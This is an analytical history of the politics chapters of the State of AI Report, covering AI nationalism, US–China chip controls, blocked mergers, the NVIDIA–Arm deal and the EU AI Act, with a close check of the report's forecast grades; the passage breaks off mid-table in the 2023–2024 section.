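# The politics chapters of the State of AI Report, 2018 to 2025: AI nationalism, chips and regulation

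## 2018 and 2019: Hogarth names AI nationalism and the report begins to track it

The State of AI Report is a free annual slide deck on artificial intelligence. Nathan Benaich, a biologist by training who invests in machine-learning start-ups, and Ian Hogarth, who co-founded the concert service Songkick and then became an angel investor, published the first edition on 29 June 2018. They wrote it together until 2022, and Benaich has continued without Hogarth, who took a UK government post in 2023. Each edition covers the past year's developments in chapters on research, industry, politics and a few other subjects, and closes with forecasts for the next twelve months. The next edition grades each forecast as a hit, a partial or a miss. The politics chapter covers regulation, the economic effects of AI and rivalry between states. Benaich wrote in a retrospective for Air Street Press, his firm's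 publication, that politics had moved from "a subplot to the main story arc".

In *State of AI*, Benaich and Hogarth (2018) declared that they were investors in or advisers to ten start-ups and eight public companies, personally or through funds. The public companies were Alphabet, NVIDIA, Facebook, Microsoft, Intel, Baidu, Amazon and Alibaba. The declaration was joint, so readers cannot tell which author had which interest. These interests matter for a chapter about chips and national technology companies, but it is hard to say which way they would bias it, because the list includes both American and Chinese firms and Hogarth's boldest proposal at the time was to take a laboratory away from Alphabet.

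The phrase "AI nationalism" is older than the report. Hogarth gave versions of a talk on the idea to researchers, investors and politicians for nine months before he published it as an essay on 13 June 2018. Matt Clifford recommended the essay that week in *Issue #19* of his newsletter, *Thoughts in Between*, and mentioned that he had discussed the idea before. The report's first edition came out sixteen days after the essay and used the phrase as the heading for five slides on national strategies.

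### The argument of the essay

In *AI Nationalism*, Hogarth predicts a new kind of geopolitics, in which states fund, protect and control their own AI industries to gain power over rivals. He describes three ways machine learning could destabilize relations between states. First, it will create huge businesses and destroy millions of jobs, so the country that invests best may end up the richest. Second, it will change warfare through cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, and an early investor could gain military supremacy. Third, it could speed up science and technology in general, which Hogarth thinks may be the most profound change. His example is a country whose lead in AI lets it build the first viable fusion reactor.

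Governments that see this coming will act, he argues, and he lists nine things they can do, roughly from the most common to the least:

1. Fund research and universities.
2. Set standards and rules that suit domestic companies.
3. Subsidise venture capital.
4. Invest directly in key companies.
5. Become a large customer of domestic companies, as Chinese governments did with SenseTime, which makes facial-recognition software.
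6. Block foreign takeovers of AI companies.
7. Block foreign investment in them.
8. Block their partnerships with foreign companies.
9. Nationalise them.

Hogarth expected much more activity at the bottom of this list within a few years, and far more spending. The UK was planning to spend around £500 million on AI over several years, and he asked what would happen if it spent closer to its annual defence budget of £45 billion. His precedent was the Manhattan Project, which went from no employees in 1941 to more than 100,000 within three years. If states expanded their AI efforts that quickly, investment could grow ten- to a hundredfold and progress would probably speed up, which would intensify the race.

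How a country fares depends on whether it has a domestic champion, a world-leading AI company with its headquarters there. In 2018 Hogarth counted seven such companies (Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu), all of them American or Chinese. Other countries face a tax problem, because automation destroys jobs in, say, Slovakia, while the profits go to a firm in California or Shenzhen that pays little tax at home and even less abroad. Hogarth quotes the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who foresaw poorer countries accepting welfare payments from the United States or China in return for letting American or Chinese AI companies profit from their citizens. Hogarth calls this "a new kind of colonialism". His early example is a March 2018 agreement under which Zimbabwe would send a database of its citizens' faces to the Chinese start-up CloudWalk. CloudWalk could use the database to improve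 its algorithms, and Zimbabwe would get access to the company's technology in return.

The essay is most specific about Britain. Hogarth considers DeepMind, the London laboratory that built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, arguably the most important AI lab in the world and the obvious candidate for a British champion, but Google had bought it in 2014 for £400 million. He concedes that Google had been an excellent parent company and that an independent DeepMind would have had to raise close to half a billion dollars with no revenue. He still thinks the UK would be better off had DeepMind stayed independent, and he asks whether the government should have blocked the sale and whether it could still buy the company back. He found neither main party ready for the question. Conservative MPs always brought up British Leyland, a carmaker whose rescue by the state went badly, while Labour wanted to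 nationalise railways and water. Clifford disagreed mildly about Labour, because people close to its leadership had told him that it was open to radical ideas about technology.

Hogarth separates predicting AI nationalism from favouring it. He calls nationalism a dangerous path and borrows George Orwell's distinction between patriotism, which is defensive, and nationalism, which seeks power over others. In the long run he wants AI to become a global public good, like GPS, under a non-profit body that would be a cross between Wikipedia and the United Nations. He does not expect to get there directly, and in the meantime he recommends "AI Patriotism" for smaller countries, because he thinks a stronger UK, Canada or South Korea would have more say when states settle the global questions. The separation is therefore incomplete, since he regrets the race as a whole but recommends that Britain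 use several of its tools. He also called for a counterweight along the lines of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, though Clifford pointed out that the plan failed.

### Criticism, and a prediction that failed

The term caught on fairly quickly. Spence (2019), in *The birth of AI nationalism*, credited Hogarth with the prediction in the *New Statesman* the following April and judged that it "does not appear to be an exaggeration". The most developed criticism came in a series of essays on AI vocabulary from the AI Now Institute, a US research group. Kerry Mackereth, in *How does AI reproduce and reinvent old nationalist projects?*, takes her definition of AI nationalism from Hogarth and a later US government commission on AI as its clearest example. (She now publishes as Kerry McInerney; she also dates Hogarth's essay to 2017,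 a year early.)

Mackereth argues that talk of an arms race presents AI as a contest with one winner, and that people who believe this will cut corners on safety and assume the worst of the other side. Her larger objection is historical. European colonisers treated machines as proof of a superior civilisation, and she argues that the idea of a race with China inherits this habit, along with the old "Yellow Peril" image of Asian people as a threat to the West. In her view, the rhetoric turns a policy dispute into a clash of civilisations that negotiation cannot resolve. She says explicitly that she is not defending the Chinese state, and she calls concern about its surveillance and repression urgent.

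Hogarth had anticipated some of this. He writes that he uses "arms race" mostly figuratively, for a competition in which each side's gains depend partly on its strength relative to the other, and to a lesser extent literally, for weapons and cyberattack. He also gives evidence against his framing. Chinese-backed deals with American start-ups rose from 19 to 31 between 2016 and 2017, and American-backed deals with Chinese start-ups rose from 5 to 20. He admits that a purely state-centred view has a weakness. In his main case, the country at risk is Britain, and the threat comes from a foreign buyer, Google, rather than from China.

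I'd put it differently for the vocabulary, however.

Hogarth compares AlphaGo's victory to Sputnik and state funding to the Manhattan Project, and readers will think of a literal race whatever he meant by the comparisons. Mackereth's criticism applies more to this imagery than to Hogarth's argument, which is based on takeovers, tax and chip imports.

Hogarth predicted that the US government would not bring antitrust action against Google and Amazon, because for now it would care more about strengthening its position against China. He cited Mark Zuckerberg's prepared notes for a Senate hearing, which included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The prediction failed. The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020, and the Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in September 2023. Hogarth's "for now" qualifies the prediction slightly, but a passage he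 quotes elsewhere in the essay was a better guide. In it, the oil historian Daniel Yergin describes how the US government championed the big oil companies at some times and attacked them at others.

### The politics chapter of 2018

Unlike the essay, which is about states, the politics chapter of the first edition is mostly about work. Of the 41 slides after the title slide, 13 report opinion surveys, 16 deal with jobs and wages, five cover national strategies, five cover chips and foreign takeovers, one compares the United States with China, and one warns about synthetic video.

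The survey slides draw on two American polls, by the Pew Research Center and the Brookings Institution. In the Pew poll, 18% of respondents knew someone who had lost a job, pay or hours to automation. Benaich and Hogarth showed that routine jobs had stagnated and workers' share of income had fallen, but wrote that it was hard to say how much of this came from automation, since offshoring, weaker unions and demographic change could also explain it. They also listed trials of basic income, such as Finland's, which paid 2,000 people €560 a month. Benaich later wrote in Air Street Press that little had changed on automation since.

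The strategy slides set out five plans:

| Plan | Announced | Money | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | July 2017 | $2.1 billion for an AI park in Beijing | A $150 billion AI industry by 2030 |
| France | March 2018 | €1.5 billion over five years | Separately, government approval for foreign takeovers of AI companies |
| South Korea | March 2016 and May 2018 | $2 billion through 2022; $1 billion chip fund through 2029 | A place in the global top four by 2022 |
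| European Commission | April 2018 | €1.5 billion through 2020, and a call for €20 billion of investment | Ethical guidelines by the end of 2018 |
| United Kingdom | April 2018 | £603 million, plus £300 million of matched private money | 1,000 AI-related PhDs by 2025 |

These sums are not directly comparable, because China's is the price of a single park and the Commission's larger figure is an amount it called on others to invest. Benaich later wrote in Air Street Press that the plans, except China's, largely lacked ambition. They were also small compared with private spending. Hogarth cites a McKinsey estimate that the largest technology companies spent $20–30 billion on AI in 2016 alone.

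The five chip slides introduce investment screening, which is government review of foreign takeovers and stakes. In the United States, a committee of officials called CFIUS conducts these reviews, and the president can block a deal on security grounds. Benaich and Hogarth reported that the United States had used CFIUS to block two important semiconductor acquisitions in the previous year. They explained that China wanted to buy foreign chip companies to catch up, because its own industry was small and it was importing $260 billion of semiconductor products a year. In the essay, Hogarth adds that these imports had overtaken China's spending on oil, and that CFIUS had even helped to stop the Chinese purchase of Aixtron, a German maker of chip equipment.

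### Three political forecasts

Benaich and Hogarth ended the first edition with eight forecasts, three of which came almost directly from the essay. They predicted that the government of an OECD country would stop an American or Chinese technology company from buying a leading machine-learning company worth more than $100 million. They also predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China, and that a major research institution would "go dark", or stop publishing key work openly, because of geopolitical concerns.

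The official scorecard in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists the takeover and chip forecasts as misses, each with the comment "Did not happen." The chip forecast was more early than wrong, because in May 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) extended US controls to certain foreign-made goods bound for the Chinese company Huawei.

The third forecast counts as correct because of two events. In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small American non-profit that works on the safety of advanced AI, announced that it would keep most of its research private by default. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, but withheld the full version.

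Neither organisation gave a geopolitical reason. Nate Soares (2018) explains MIRI's policy in *2018 Update Our New Research Directions*. The institute was in a hurry, its half-formed ideas were of little use to outsiders, and its researchers thought more freely when they did not have to worry about publishing. It also feared that insights into safety might help others build more powerful AI. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gives "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" as the reason and lists fake news articles, impersonation, abusive content and spam. OpenAI came closest to geopolitics when it noted that some malicious actors online are political.

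The rest of the wording also fits only loosely. MIRI did stop publishing key work, but it hardly counts as a major research institution. OpenAI was a major one, but it published the GPT-2 paper and a smaller model immediately, a larger version in May 2019, and eventually the full model with its weights, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*.

Hogarth's essay offers some support for the grade. In it, he used "go dark" for laboratories that stop publishing to avoid helping malicious actors, including terrorists and rogue states, and gave as an example a sentence from OpenAI's charter about publishing less for reasons of safety and security. OpenAI quoted the same sentence when it withheld GPT-2. Hogarth had therefore anticipated a real development, and GPT-2 would have been decent evidence for a forecast about security concerns, but this forecast specified geopolitical concerns. On the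 official page for the first edition, *State of AI Report 2018*, Benaich and Hogarth (2018) warn that a later event can resemble a forecast's topic without meeting its original conditions. By that standard this forecast was a miss, or partly correct if graded generously. None of the three forecasts came true as written within its year.

### The second edition

By the time the second edition appeared on 28 June 2019, the United States had begun to turn to export controls, a stronger tool than investment screening. These rules forbid the sale of listed goods or know-how to certain countries or buyers, or require a licence for it. They can stop a foreign company from buying a firm's products, whereas screening only stops it from buying the firm itself. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the US controls.

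Benaich and Hogarth covered a proposal to apply export controls to machine learning itself. A 2018 law required the Commerce Department to identify "emerging" technologies essential to national security, and in November its Bureau of Industry and Security requested public comment on how to do so in *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018). The notice names 14 broad fields. Its entries under AI cover most of the subject, including deep learning, reinforcement learning, computer vision, language processing and AI chips. Any technology on the final list would need a licence for export to countries under a US arms embargo, as China has been since 1989.

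The two tools were also linked. The law firm Covington explained in *Commerce Requests Comment on Criteria for Identifying Emerging Technologies That Are Essential* (2018) that anything the bureau controlled as an emerging technology would automatically count as a "critical technology" when CFIUS reviewed a foreign investment. But the notice only requested comments and was not binding, and the bureau said it did not want to extend its jurisdiction to fundamental research.

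Researchers were affected anyway, through a different list. On 16 May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 affiliates on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans may supply only under licence. Six days later the IEEE, the engineering association that sponsors the computer-vision conference CVPR, issued a statement restricting members from listed companies. Synced (2019) reported that the conference's parent committee tried to reassure people by explaining that the limits affected only who could review papers and that anyone could still attend. The organisers attributed the trouble to the trade dispute in their letter of welcome (CVPR, 2019). On 2 June, two weeks before the conference opened, the IEEE replaced its statement and lifted the limits on reviewers (IEEE, 2019). Benaich and Hogarth gave the affair a slide at the end of June but left out the reversal,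 which fitted the idea of AI nationalism less well. Although the limits lasted less than two weeks, they show that a trade measure can affect peer review within days.

The second edition added the label "AI Federalism" for the European Union. The label suited the European Commission's plan, a joint effort by 28 states, better than "AI nationalism", which Benaich and Hogarth had used a year earlier. They also reported on Finland, which aimed to teach the basics of AI to 1% of its population.

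The slides on surveillance in Xinjiang, the region of western China where the state persecutes Uyghurs, changed the tone more. Hogarth's essay had treated a government's purchases from a facial-recognition company as industrial policy, but in Xinjiang the same kind of purchase was a means of repression. A ranking of countries by AI strength doesn't account for that use.

*State of AI Report 2019* also had a chapter on China's research, hardware and industry. Benaich and Hogarth (2019) found that Chinese research was closing the gap in influence, while the country still ran a large trade deficit in semiconductors. They also questioned China's patent numbers, noting that owners had stopped paying to maintain 91% of Chinese design patents by their fifth year, and 61% of utility-model patents, a category for smaller inventions.

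Benaich and Hogarth gave geopolitics more room in the second edition but stopped forecasting it. The edition's six forecasts cover subjects such as language start-ups, self-driving mileage and university degrees. None concerns chips, takeovers or trade, although the Huawei listing had come only six weeks earlier. The forecast closest to politics was that a major AI company would substantially change how it governs itself. The State of AI Report grades it a miss, with the comment "Nope, business as usual."

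## 2020 to 2022: chip supply, foreign takeovers and the first AI law

The third edition of the *State of AI Report* came out on 1 October 2020, just after the United States had stopped a Taiwanese factory from making chips for Huawei. Its politics chapter has seven consecutive slides on chips (Hogarth and Benaich, 2020).

Huawei designed its own Kirin processors, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) made them. TSMC could still do so after Huawei was put on the Entity List in 2019. But the rule of May 2020 required foreign manufacturers that used American chip-making equipment to get a US licence before supplying certain chips to Huawei. TSMC took its last orders from Huawei on 15 May, and Hogarth and Benaich reported that Huawei's supply would run out by mid-September. Huawei had just become the first company other than Apple or Samsung to lead the smartphone market in nine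 years.

The episode explains why the chapter turned to chips. Only a handful of factories make advanced chips, and a government with power over the equipment in those factories can cut off a customer in another country. Research papers and code are harder to control because they cross borders easily. The American government had considered licensing exports of machine learning itself, but had only requested comments on the idea when the 2019 edition covered it.

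TSMC was the extreme case. In 2020 it was the only company that could make 5-nanometre chips (chipmakers label manufacturing generations in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean more advanced processes). It spent as much on research as SMIC, the Shanghai manufacturer Huawei was turning to, earned in revenue. The United States depended on TSMC too. Intel had announced delays to its next chips and might outsource some production, and TSMC was the natural choice. TSMC promised a $12 billion factory in Arizona that would make 5-nanometre chips from 2024, but it expected to start 3-nanometre production in Taiwan as early as 2022, so the American plant would open a generation behind.

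China set up a $29 billion state-backed fund to reduce its dependence on American chip technology, its second such fund since 2014. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC more than doubled its planned capital spending for the year, to $6.7 billion, and two government-backed start-ups each hired about 50 TSMC employees. The US government then sanctioned SMIC too, saying that exports to it might end up in military use. A bipartisan bill in the US Senate proposed $22 billion in chip subsidies, at a time when the US designed over half of the world's advanced chips but made 12% of them.

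Benaich and Hogarth put China's annual chip imports at $260 billion in the 2018 edition, $200 billion in the 2020 edition and $350 billion in the 2021 edition. The 2020 edition's figure looks much too low, because the 2021 edition also reports that imports grew 14.6% over 2019, which implies about $305 billion in 2019.

Facial recognition took up nine of the chapter's 40 slides, more than chips did. Those nine slides included the cases of two men whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested after false matches. Jobs and wages took up two slides, down from 16 in 2018. CloudWalk, the company from Hogarth's Zimbabwe example, was now under US trade restrictions, yet it had raised $254 million from Chinese provincial and city funds. Rivalry with China could also lead the US to loosen controls. The State Department relaxed its limits on drone exports, and the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued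 that the old limits had let China capture much of the market.

### Blocked mergers and new screening laws

Hogarth and Benaich listed seven international bids to show how political chip mergers had become:

| Date | Buyer | Target | Price | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Fujian Grand Chip (China) | Aixtron (Germany) | $723 million | United States and Germany blocked it |
| September 2017 | Canyon Bridge (China) | Lattice (US) | $1.3 billion | United States blocked it |
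| March 2018 | Broadcom (formerly Singapore) | Qualcomm (US) | $117 billion | United States blocked it |
| July 2018 | Qualcomm (US) | NXP (Netherlands) | $44 billion | China blocked it |
| April 2020 | Canyon Bridge (China) | Imagination (UK) | Not given | UK and United States in effect blocked a full takeover |
| April 2020 | NVIDIA (US) | Mellanox (Israel) | $6.9 billion | China allowed it |
| July 2020 | Siemens (Germany) | Avatar (US) | Not given | Undecided |

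The State of AI Report concluded that governments had blocked "the vast majority" of acquisitions. Five of the seven listed did fail, but these were famous disputes, so they are weak evidence about chip mergers in general. The list is more useful for seeing which governments blocked which buyers. China's was the only government on it that blocked an American buyer. Hogarth had worried in 2018 that a European government would let an American company buy a European one, and the list includes no case of an American ally refusing an American buyer.

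On the next slide, headed "AI Nationalism", Hogarth and Benaich wrote that the essay and the report had predicted that political leaders would start to question purchases of important AI start-ups, and that new laws suggested this was happening. They gave three examples. In June 2020 the UK extended its merger powers to AI companies with revenue above £1 million. The same month, Germany passed a law that let its government review or block non-EU investments in robotics, AI and semiconductors at a stake of 10% or more, down from 25%. Japan required foreign investors to report and undergo inspection when they bought 10% of a listed company or any shares in an unlisted one.

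Screening spread, as Hogarth had expected. I'd give the essay only partial credit, because the prediction on the slide is weaker than the report's formal one. In 2018 Benaich and Hogarth forecast that an OECD government would block a purchase, and that forecast failed. The slide's version required only that leaders "question" purchases and pass laws that would let them intervene.

Two of the examples are also weak evidence for the essay's reasoning. Hogarth and Benaich thought the EU's 2019 rules had probably influenced the German law, and the Japanese law, as they describe it, does not single out AI.

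Four more slides carried the "AI Nationalism" heading. Two covered the United States, where the government proposed spending $1.5 billion on non-military AI research in 2021 and a Senate bill proposed $100 billion over five years for technologies in which the winner would be "the superpower of the future". Another described China's plan for twenty cities to test AI policies by 2023. In the fourth, Britain appears mainly as a country being forced to choose between the United States and China. Its government had reversed its policy on Huawei under pressure from Washington and a new group of Conservative MPs, against the advice of its own cybersecurity chief.

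### NVIDIA's bid for Arm

Arm, a company based in Cambridge, designs processors and licenses the designs to other firms. More than 95% of smartphones depend on these designs. Arm had been foreign-owned since 2016, when the Japanese group SoftBank bought it. In September 2020, NVIDIA, the American maker of the chips most used in AI research, agreed to buy Arm for $40 billion and allowed 18 months to complete the purchase.

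Hermann Hauser, an investor who helped spin Arm out of Acorn Computers in 1990, opposed the sale. He expected job losses like those in Bristol after NVIDIA bought the chip company Icera in 2011. He also argued that Arm would lose its neutrality, because many of its European licensees competed with NVIDIA. He most feared that Arm would become a tool of American trade policy. Washington could then stop chosen companies from using Arm's designs, and Arm would eventually split into an American half and a Chinese half. Hauser attributed this power to CFIUS, but the US cuts off customers through export controls, as it had just done to Huawei.

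These objections have different remedies. Selling Arm to any large chipmaker, British or foreign, would have threatened its neutrality, and competition law could deal with that. Only the fear about Washington depended on NVIDIA being American. The Labour opposition asked for legally binding assurances that Arm's headquarters would stay in the UK, but these would not have protected Arm's neutrality or its Chinese customers.

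Hogarth and Benaich ended the 2020 edition by predicting that NVIDIA would not complete its purchase of Arm. Benaich and his fund disclosed that they held shares in Graphcore, a British rival of NVIDIA in AI chips. The forecast was listed among predictions for the next 12 months, but NVIDIA did not plan to complete the deal until March 2022, so the forecast was almost certain to come true within that period. If it was instead about the final outcome, it could not yet be graded in October 2021.

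*State of AI Report* (Hogarth and Benaich, 2021) still counted the prediction about NVIDIA's takeover of Arm as correct, because NVIDIA had missed its deadline and the deal was under investigation. The deadline was actually five months away, and NVIDIA had only announced that it would miss it and needed until September 2022. However, the deal did face obstacles. Arm's customers and NVIDIA's competitors objected, the British government was resisting, and NVIDIA had not applied to China's competition authorities until eight months after announcing the deal, and their review could add up to 18 months.

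NVIDIA and SoftBank abandoned the Arm deal in February 2022, so the forecast was also right in the stronger sense. Hogarth and Benaich (2022), in *State of AI Report*, blamed geopolitical and competition objections. They calculated that NVIDIA's value had risen by $295 billion while it waited, more than seven times its offer for Arm.

After NVIDIA's deal to buy Arm collapsed, the State of AI Report also revised an older grade. A slide of late verdicts gave a "Yes" to the failed 2018 forecast that an OECD government would block a takeover, on the grounds that the UK "amongst others" had blocked NVIDIA. The same slide describes the deal as cancelled, which is more accurate, since the companies withdrew before any government had issued a final ban. The forecast also concerned a machine-learning company, whereas Arm designs chips, and the deal collapsed more than two years too late. The US Federal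 Trade Commission had itself sued to stop the deal in December 2021, and an American regulator opposing an American buyer fits competition policy better than AI nationalism. The report's official scorecard does not include the revision.

### Semiconductor sovereignty and military AI in 2021

In the 2021 edition, published on 12 October, Hogarth and Benaich moved chips to the industry chapter. They had seven slides on the subject, including the one on Arm, so comparing only the politics chapters would give the false impression that they had lost interest in it.

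During the pandemic, lockdowns and rising demand pushed waiting times for chips beyond four months, and by the middle of the year carmakers had built four million fewer cars than expected. Governments on both sides of the Atlantic now wanted "semiconductor sovereignty", meaning a supply chain that no other country could interrupt. Hogarth and Benaich doubted that they could afford it. The United States and Europe had earmarked $200 billion, but the upfront cost would be more than $1 trillion, about six times what the whole chip industry had spent on research and capital equipment in 2019. The cost was so high because countries had specialised for thirty years, leaving more than 50 points in the supply chain where a single region provided at least 65% of the world's supply.

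The comparison is a good argument against complete self-sufficiency, but a country can recover some of its lost share of chip manufacturing without making everything itself. The American subsidy bill, which had grown to $52 billion by the time the Senate passed it in June 2021, was a response to the fall in the US share from 37% in 1990 to 12%.

The chip supply chain depends on one Dutch company, ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. These machines print the finest patterns on silicon, and TSMC needs them for its most advanced chips. Each cost $150 million, had more than 100,000 parts and filled 40 freight containers. Hogarth and Benaich forecast that ASML's market value would rise from $367 billion to $500 billion within a year. Despite its monopoly, ASML's value fell to about $165 billion as the market declined.

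The politics chapter again covered military AI, in seven slides, and the report's summary said that AI was "now literally an arms race". In 2018 Hogarth had used the term mostly figuratively. The new evidence included an Israeli drone swarm over Gaza, thought to be the first used in combat, and a US Air Force test in which software derived from DeepMind's work on games controlled the radar of a U-2 spy plane. The Pentagon had asked for $874 million for AI, and Microsoft had won a contract worth up to $22 billion for soldiers' headsets. The slides cover weapons and spending by the United States, Israel, Britain and the EU but no Chinese or Russian systems, so they don't provide evidence of a race between the two sides.

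In 2020, Hogarth and Benaich predicted that a wave of Chinese and European defence start-ups would together raise more than $100 million within a year. They graded the forecast a miss in 2021, then changed the grade to "Yes" in 2022 because Helsing, a German company, had raised about that much. But Helsing was only one company, and it announced the money in November 2021, after the forecast's one-year period had ended. Hogarth was also an investor in Helsing, as the 2022 edition discloses in its list of conflicts. The official scorecard still lists the forecast as a miss.

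### The AI Act as proposed

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Like the EU's data protection law, it would apply to foreign companies whose systems people used in the EU. Hogarth and Benaich divided its rules into three levels of risk:

- **Prohibited:** systems that manipulate people subliminally or exploit vulnerable groups, social scoring, and real-time biometric identification at a distance, with exceptions.
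- **High-risk:** safety components of larger systems, and systems that can affect fundamental rights, for example in welfare, medicine or transport.
- **Low-risk:** everything else.

Providers of high-risk systems would have to manage risks, document how the systems work, keep logs, make outputs interpretable, meet standards of accuracy and security, and ensure human oversight. Fines could reach €30 million or 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. Hogarth and Benaich added that all systems would face some minimal duties, but their examples cover only the duty to tell people when they are dealing with emotion recognition, biometric categorisation or a deepfake.

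The State of AI Report called the EU's proposed AI law a step in the right direction and the EU a "heavy handed" first mover. Its best objection was that researchers could not yet reliably measure fairness, interpretability or robustness, so inspectors would lack the standards they needed to check high-risk systems. It also cited the Commission's estimate that compliance would cost the industry €1.6–3.3 billion in 2025 if the strict rules covered a tenth of systems, far less than the $200 billion that governments were setting aside for chips. The 2022 edition predicted that the law would take effect in the second half of 2023, about a year before it did.

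China also drafted rules for recommendation algorithms, which would require companies to tell users when an algorithm was at work and forbid unreasonable price differences based on a customer's profile. Hogarth and Benaich saw the rules as a clear sign that China wanted to weaken its large technology companies, including Alibaba and Tencent. Hogarth had counted both as champions three years earlier, so the rules complicate the idea that states nurture their champions.

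### Chip controls and subsidies in 2022

On 7 October 2022 the United States issued broad new controls on the sale of advanced chips and chip-making tools to China. The fifth edition appeared four days later and did not mention them. Hogarth and Benaich did cover an earlier order, reported in the press at the beginning of September, for NVIDIA and AMD to stop exporting their latest AI chips to China. One of the articles they cited also reported that the Biden administration was about to formalise such curbs.

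Hogarth and Benaich's analysis of the order also holds for the wider rules. All the large Chinese technology companies used NVIDIA's chips, and the two doubted that Chinese designers such as Biren could replace them soon, since only TSMC could manufacture at the leading edge. They also expected the ban to make China speed up its own chip development. On military use, they relied on the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, which had examined 24 public contracts of the Chinese armed forces and state defence companies from 2020. American companies had designed nearly all of the 97 AI chips in those contracts. This small sample shows that Chinese military buyers preferred American designs, but it is weak evidence of how much their capabilities depended on them.

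In August, the CHIPS and Science Act had provided $53 billion for American chip research, training and manufacturing, and a 25% tax credit for investment. The slide's title gives a figure of $250 billion for semiconductors, which its text does not support. Companies that took the money could not expand or upgrade their operations in China for ten years, so Samsung and TSMC had to choose between American money and growth in China. Hogarth and Benaich expected slow results because the United States was building chip factories 42% more slowly than thirty years before.

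They also changed the result of their failed 2018 forecast about Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers to "Yes", citing the Act's restriction on China. The Huawei rule would have been better evidence. The official scorecard does not include this revision either.

The research chapter compared Chinese and American research output using two counts of AI papers, neither of which measures quality. The result depended on the database. In one count, US-based authors published more papers than Chinese authors in 2022, although Chinese output was growing faster. In the other, which included a large Chinese-language database, Chinese institutions had written 4.5 times as many papers as American ones since 2010.

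### Safety gets its own chapter

The phrase "AI nationalism" headed five slides in 2020 and none in 2021, when the closest equivalent was a line in the summary about large language models becoming "nationalised" as each country wanted its own. It did not appear at all in 2022. Hogarth co-wrote the 2021 and 2022 editions, so his departure cannot explain why the phrase disappeared.

Eleven of the 28 politics slides in 2021 carried the heading "AI Safety" or "AI Governance". Hogarth and Benaich counted fewer than 100 researchers at seven leading organisations who worked on alignment, the problem of giving powerful AI systems goals that match human interests. They also reported that DeepMind had tried and failed to win more independence from Google. In 2018 Hogarth had wanted DeepMind to be independent for Britain's sake, but its founders reportedly wanted independence because they thought no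 single company should control artificial general intelligence (AGI), a future system that could match or exceed human abilities in every area.

In 2022 safety got its own chapter, with 12 slides after the title page, as many as politics. Half of the safety slides explained research, such as training models on human feedback or attacking them to find flaws, and others were political. Hogarth and Benaich praised the UK for stating in its national strategy that it took the long-term risk of misaligned AGI seriously, and estimated that about 300 researchers worked full-time on safety. They named Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Foundation as a leading funder of the field, a month before his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt.

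Two of the nine forecasts followed from the new chapter. One was that investors and donors would put more than $100 million into organisations dedicated to alignment. The State of AI Report grades it a hit because Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI staff, raised up to $4 billion in September 2023. If Anthropic counted, the forecast was easy to meet, since the company had already raised $580 million in 2022. Anthropic also builds the powerful models whose risks alignment researchers study, and Hogarth was one of its investors.

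The other forecast was that at least one elected politician in the UK, the United States or the EU would back a proposal to regulate AGI laboratories like biosafety laboratories, which must meet stricter containment rules when they handle more dangerous germs. The State of AI Report grades it a miss because no politician had backed that model, although calls for regulation had grown louder.

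## 2023 and 2024: Hogarth goes into government, and safety summits and AI laws fill the chapter

Six months after the 2022 edition, Hogarth argued in a *Financial Times* essay, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023), that the companies building the most powerful AI should slow down. He uses "God-like AI" to mean an AGI that learns without supervision and can transform the world around it. He warned that it could be "a force beyond our control or understanding" and might make humanity obsolete or destroy it.

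Longreads (2023), which recommended the essay, says Hogarth asked companies to do more alignment research, cooperate instead of competing, and be open to some government oversight. According to a column republished by Today in the Markets, his requests to governments included having legislators question the heads of AI laboratories under oath and creating an international agency for AGI research, modelled on the particle physics laboratory CERN, to end the race between private companies. He had already hoped in 2018 that AI would become a global public good, but he then advised Britain to strengthen its own position first.

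On 18 June 2023 the British government made Ian Hogarth chair of its Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are large general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (UK Government, 2023) says the taskforce had an initial £100 million and that Hogarth would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The government copied this arrangement from the taskforce that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines. Clifford, whose newsletter had recommended the 2018 essay, had been interim chair, according to a briefing from the technology festival CogX. The briefing also cited Hogarth's work on AI nationalism as one of his credentials.

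The taskforce began with a more nationalist purpose than the one it became known for. Carter reported in *Chair of UK Gov's Foundation Model Taskforce Announced* that the money was meant to build "sovereign capabilities" in foundation models as well as to guide safety research. The sovereign aim resembles what Hogarth had recommended to Britain in 2018. By the time he was appointed, the government was emphasising safety research to prepare for a global summit later that year.

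By September the body was called the Frontier AI Taskforce, the name Hogarth used when he gave evidence to a UK Parliament committee. It became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The taskforce's first progress report announced an advisory board that included the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and partnerships with outside groups that test models for dangerous abilities. The taskforce also prepared demonstrations of AI risks for the summit.

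Hogarth agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models or tools for making them safe. The agreement clearly covered his stake in Anthropic, but it may not have covered his stake in the defence company Helsing.

### How the 2023 edition sorted governments

The sixth edition appeared on 12 October 2023, without Hogarth. Within three weeks, the United States rewrote its chip controls, President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and Britain held its summit at Bletchley Park. The 2023 politics chapter therefore predates these events, and the 2024 edition was the first to cover them.

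Benaich and his team argued that national approaches to regulation were settling into a few types. Britain and India relied on existing laws. The EU and China were writing laws specifically for AI. The United States and Canada were somewhere in between, with voluntary commitments and state laws in the American case and a slimmed-down version of the EU's AI Act in the Canadian one. A year later, Benaich and Chalmers updated most of these entries:

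| Government | 2023 edition | 2024 edition |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | No new law needed; early access to models from three laboratories | A new government plans a narrow law on frontier models, but slowly |
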